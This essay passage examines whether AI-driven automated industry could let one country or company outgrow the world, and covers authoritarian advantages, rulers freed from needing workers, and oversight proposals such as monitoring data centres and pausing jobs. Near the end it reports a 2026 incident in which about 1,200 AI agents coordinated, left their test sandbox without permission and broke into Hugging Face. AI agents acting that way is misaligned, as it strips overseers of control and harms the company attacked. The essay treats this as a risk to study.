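The advantage eventually approaches 3.3-fold, rather than fourfold, because this economy takes slightly more than a year to double. The gap in automated factory capacity is wider at first. After four years, the leader has 4.3 times as much as the follower, and this capacity might matter more in a war than total output.

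A lead widens if the leader reinvests a larger share of its output, as in the earlier example of two rival countries, or if growth accelerates. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, the low end of the range that Forethought's learning curves suggest. Ignoring the slow transition, both countries initially grow at 0.7 a year, and the follower again starts two years later and learns nothing from the leader.

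| Years since the leader began | Advantage with steady growth | Leader's output with acceleration | Follower's output with acceleration | Advantage with acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1-fold | 5.2 | 1 | 5.2-fold |
| 4 | 4.1-fold | 61 | 5.2 | 12-fold |
| 5 | 4.1-fold | 410 | 15 | 27-fold |

The follower stays two years behind, but the gap widens because each year brings more growth. By the fifth year, the leader would exceed the roughly 330-fold growth that solar power on all the world's land would allow, so its growth would have to slow before then, and the follower would begin to catch up.

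Higher output doesn't guarantee that a country can defeat its rivals. The United States vastly outproduced North Vietnam and still lost the war. A country with nuclear weapons could also threaten retaliation against a rival with a hundred times as many factories, unless the rival found a way to stop every missile. Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest reason to doubt that industrial growth would lead directly to world domination.

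In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. GDP has recently doubled about every 30 years, so the comparison makes some sense if the leader doubled its GDP by inventing better technology. A larger economy alone doesn't give a country that lead. American GDP is about eight times Britain's, which is three doublings, but American weapons aren't 90 years ahead.

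### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could become dominant by growing, without attacking anyone. If growth accelerates and countries don't share technology or trade, the largest economy grows fastest and its share of world output rises towards 100%. If countries trade, growth depends on the size of the whole trading group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a larger group and outgrow it. To be sure of staying ahead, a country or alliance would need more than half of world output.

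A head start could be enough to pass that mark. If American output quadrupled before any other country's changed, the American share would rise from 25% to 57%. With the slower transition in the table above, it would reach only 28% after two years and level off just above 52%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so an alliance could pass the mark without a head start.

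No country makes everything it needs. Without foreign suppliers, the United States would have to reinvent ASML's lithography machines, for example. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year could make up that loss in about 19 months. But this assumes it could keep doubling without the machines it used to import, which is doubtful if it needs them to make chips. A gradual separation, in which a country builds up domestic suppliers first, is more plausible.

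The strongest objection is that countries that are behind can copy the leader's technology. Japan, South Korea and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology already developed elsewhere. American AI companies would also have good reasons to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought describes American AI teaching German workers to build better robots in German factories, so that the next generation of robots would start out in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales.

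Copying isn't automatic, though. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. AI workers might make catching up easier, because a country could import skills together with the machines if someone were willing to sell them.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying once AI systems do the secret work, because there would be no human employees to leak it. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of months or years and nobody attacked or embargoed it. Energy would not immediately rule this out, since solar panels covering 1% of the world's land, an area about the size of Mongolia, could supply around 60 terawatts, over three times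 current world use. But an embargo on chips and machine tools would probably stop a small country.

A single company would find it even harder. Forethought estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion could pass that in nine doublings, but if it had only nine months before its rivals caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month. Forethought first thought this unlikely but later called it more plausible, because AI might already be far beyond human level when the building began. Monthly doubling is still much faster than the evidence on construction and equipment supports.

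Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop them from copying it. An alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips is more likely to make that effort than one country acting alone. The lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim the resources of space, which include more than a billion times the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

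### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and could win the industrial race after losing the race to develop advanced AI. Such governments can hold down consumption, take land and ignore residents who object to a new factory. Forethought likewise expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger role if progress depends on building factories, because they have strong industry and more permissive rules.

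China builds factories and installs robots quickly, but its suppliers, engineers and experience explain at least part of that speed. Many dictatorships have hardly any industry. In the Second World War, American tank production grew much faster than Soviet production. That comparison is imperfect because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, but it shows that a democracy can build quickly when its voters support the effort.

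Authoritarian countries could have a real advantage in peacetime, because voters in democracies who feared losing their jobs might not support automating physical production. The advantage would be smaller if authoritarian countries still had to buy the best chips and chipmaking machines from democracies.

### Rulers who need neither workers nor taxpayers

Governments have usually needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. Some oil-rich governments already ignore their citizens because oil revenue funds them, and Binder thinks full automation could put every state in that position. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out that economic growth would no longer depend on population size either.

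The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself contributes to dictatorship, since many oil states had weak institutions before they found any. Established courts, parties and elections could survive automation for a long time, and voters could use them to claim a share of what the machines produced.

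Automation could be worse than oil in other ways. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. Oil states also need foreign customers, and most buy their weapons abroad. A government that controlled fully automated mines, factories and armed forces would have no workers who could strike, and it might not need customers either.

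Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that automating important state functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. This could happen well before industry is fully automated, because office work and some weapons are easier to automate than mines and construction.

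Manual workers would probably keep their bargaining power for longer, since factories may need more of them during the first years of an industrial boom. Those years may be the best time to settle who will own the machines and how to share their output. If private companies own nearly everything, the government will depend on a few owners for taxes instead of millions of workers.

### Warning time and control points

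New industry is slower to build and harder to hide than new software. AI companies could automate much of their own research before outsiders noticed, whereas new chip factories take years to build and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Any danger that depends on a large automated industry should therefore come with several years of warning.

The need for factories also spreads power among more countries. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion based on software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If better chip technology is needed too, those owners would have to share power with the companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress also needs more factories, power would spread further across industry. So a slow industrial route may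 be less likely than a fast software route to put one small group in charge.

Governments can slow other countries down through the few companies that dominate advanced chipmaking, but only while nobody has an alternative. The longer a rapidly growing industry exists, the more substitutes it can develop, and export controls give other countries a reason to start developing them early.

Satellite images also show less about robots than about data centres. They can reveal a new factory, but not who controls its machines or how many of its tasks still need people, although an empty car park would suggest that few people work there. A rival that sees the factory can attack it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that states could threaten or use force first if they expect another state to gain a decisive military lead. A slow and visible build-up gives them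 time to negotiate or to prepare an attack.

Some serious harms don't require industrial growth. The same paper describes a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills, coordinated with one another, reached the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They used existing computers. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon wouldn't have to wait for robot factories either, so people couldn't detect these dangers in advance by watching factories.

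A larger industry could also make people safer by providing protective equipment, medicines, stronger power grids and more computers for AI safety research. Binder calculates that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone in the world could have the living standard of a wealthy American. None of this would happen automatically, since the same factories could make weapons, but slowing industrial growth would delay potential improvements in safety as well as comfort.

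### Proposals that involve chips, power and robots

Most of the proposals in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concern AI research, but several would work through hardware. Governments would more closely monitor data centres that run automated AI research, and agree on ways to pause particular jobs there in an emergency. Some tests would have to run on networks with no outside connection. The paper also suggests placing independent inspectors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

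Between countries, it recommends sharing incident reports, agreeing on early warning signs and developing ways to check compliance with any agreement on the pace of AI. Governments should also decide whether and how they would deter another country from rapidly expanding automated research.

Data centres are a sensible place to start because there are few very large ones and they are hard to conceal. Inspectors would still need to find out what the chips were doing, and more efficient software could let smaller sites do dangerous work. The paper also warns that a government could misuse the power to pause research by slowing every company except its favourite.

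*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposed spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them. This would make a seizure of power harder. But it could also produce more factories, and more governments would have to agree before anyone could slow production down.

Governments have so far acted mostly for narrower reasons. The Texas pause, for example, was not a response to fears of losing control of AI. Even so, safety regulators would need much of the information it made developers disclose, and its exemptions show how easily governments can lose this kind of control over developers. American export controls on AI chips restrict foreign buyers but don't limit how fast the industry grows at home.

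Cotra proposes mapping everything that goes into producing AI, from mines and power stations to fabs, and recording which tasks people still do. This is the most useful proposal for robots and one of the simplest. Repeating the survey every year would show how many people AI systems depend on and how fast that number is falling. It would need cooperation from companies that publish little about their factories, but nobody would have to stop building during the survey.
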